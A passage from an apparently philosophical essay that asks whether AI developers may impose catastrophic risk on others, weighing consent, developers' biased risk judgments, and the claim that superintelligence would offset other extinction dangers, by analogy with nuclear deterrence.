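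A critic complained that Bostrom's analogy leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that his analysis could inform it. That is right for surgery, but nobody is proposing to let the farmer decide about AI. Häggström would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would still expose a minority to the risk against its will, but a world vote would be much better evidence of what people want than a developer's guess.

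One of Bostrom's sources suggests that such guesses are unreliable. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom cites the study to show that old people value continued life, but it also gives reason to doubt that the old and sick have little to lose from a gamble.

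The people who run AI companies may be especially poor judges of what risks others would accept. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even riskier gambles. An executive could therefore sincerely accept the same risk as everyone else and still accept far too much.

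### Protection from other dangers

Developers can also argue AI would protect people from other disasters. Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Aaronson thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it.

Like the defence of deterrence, this defence is that taking one risk of catastrophe reduces another. Shiffrin's objection does not apply, because surviving a plague is not a pure benefit. The defence also applies to the farmer more fully than the defence of deterrence does, since a plague that threatened Chicago would threaten her too. If Aaronson's estimates were right, AI would not raise her chance of dying in a global catastrophe, so she would have little ex ante complaint about the danger.

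Developers who argue that superintelligence would reduce other extinction risks have to compare the total danger with their policy to the total danger without it, which defenders of deterrence often avoided doing. Suppose that other threats have a 3 percent chance of causing extinction this century and superintelligence would remove a third of that danger. That benefit would justify adding at most 1 percentage point of risk from AI, which is less than most of the experts' estimates. Developers would also have to show that safer measures could not achieve the same reduction. Better ventilation and stocks of masks would give some protection from a new virus, and so might a narrow AI system that only designs vaccines.

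Some of the dangers also come from AI. If today's models help terrorists design a virus, a later model that helps stop the virus restores some of the safety the farmer lost because of AI. Similarly, a company that polluted her well may owe her a filter, but it cannot count the clean water as a benefit that entitles it to keep polluting.

The later model may still be worth building. Bostrom points out that a pause could prolong people's exposure to dangers from existing AI. But if each generation of AI creates dangers that only the next can control, developers will always have a reason to continue, much as each superpower's missiles gave the other a reason to keep its own.
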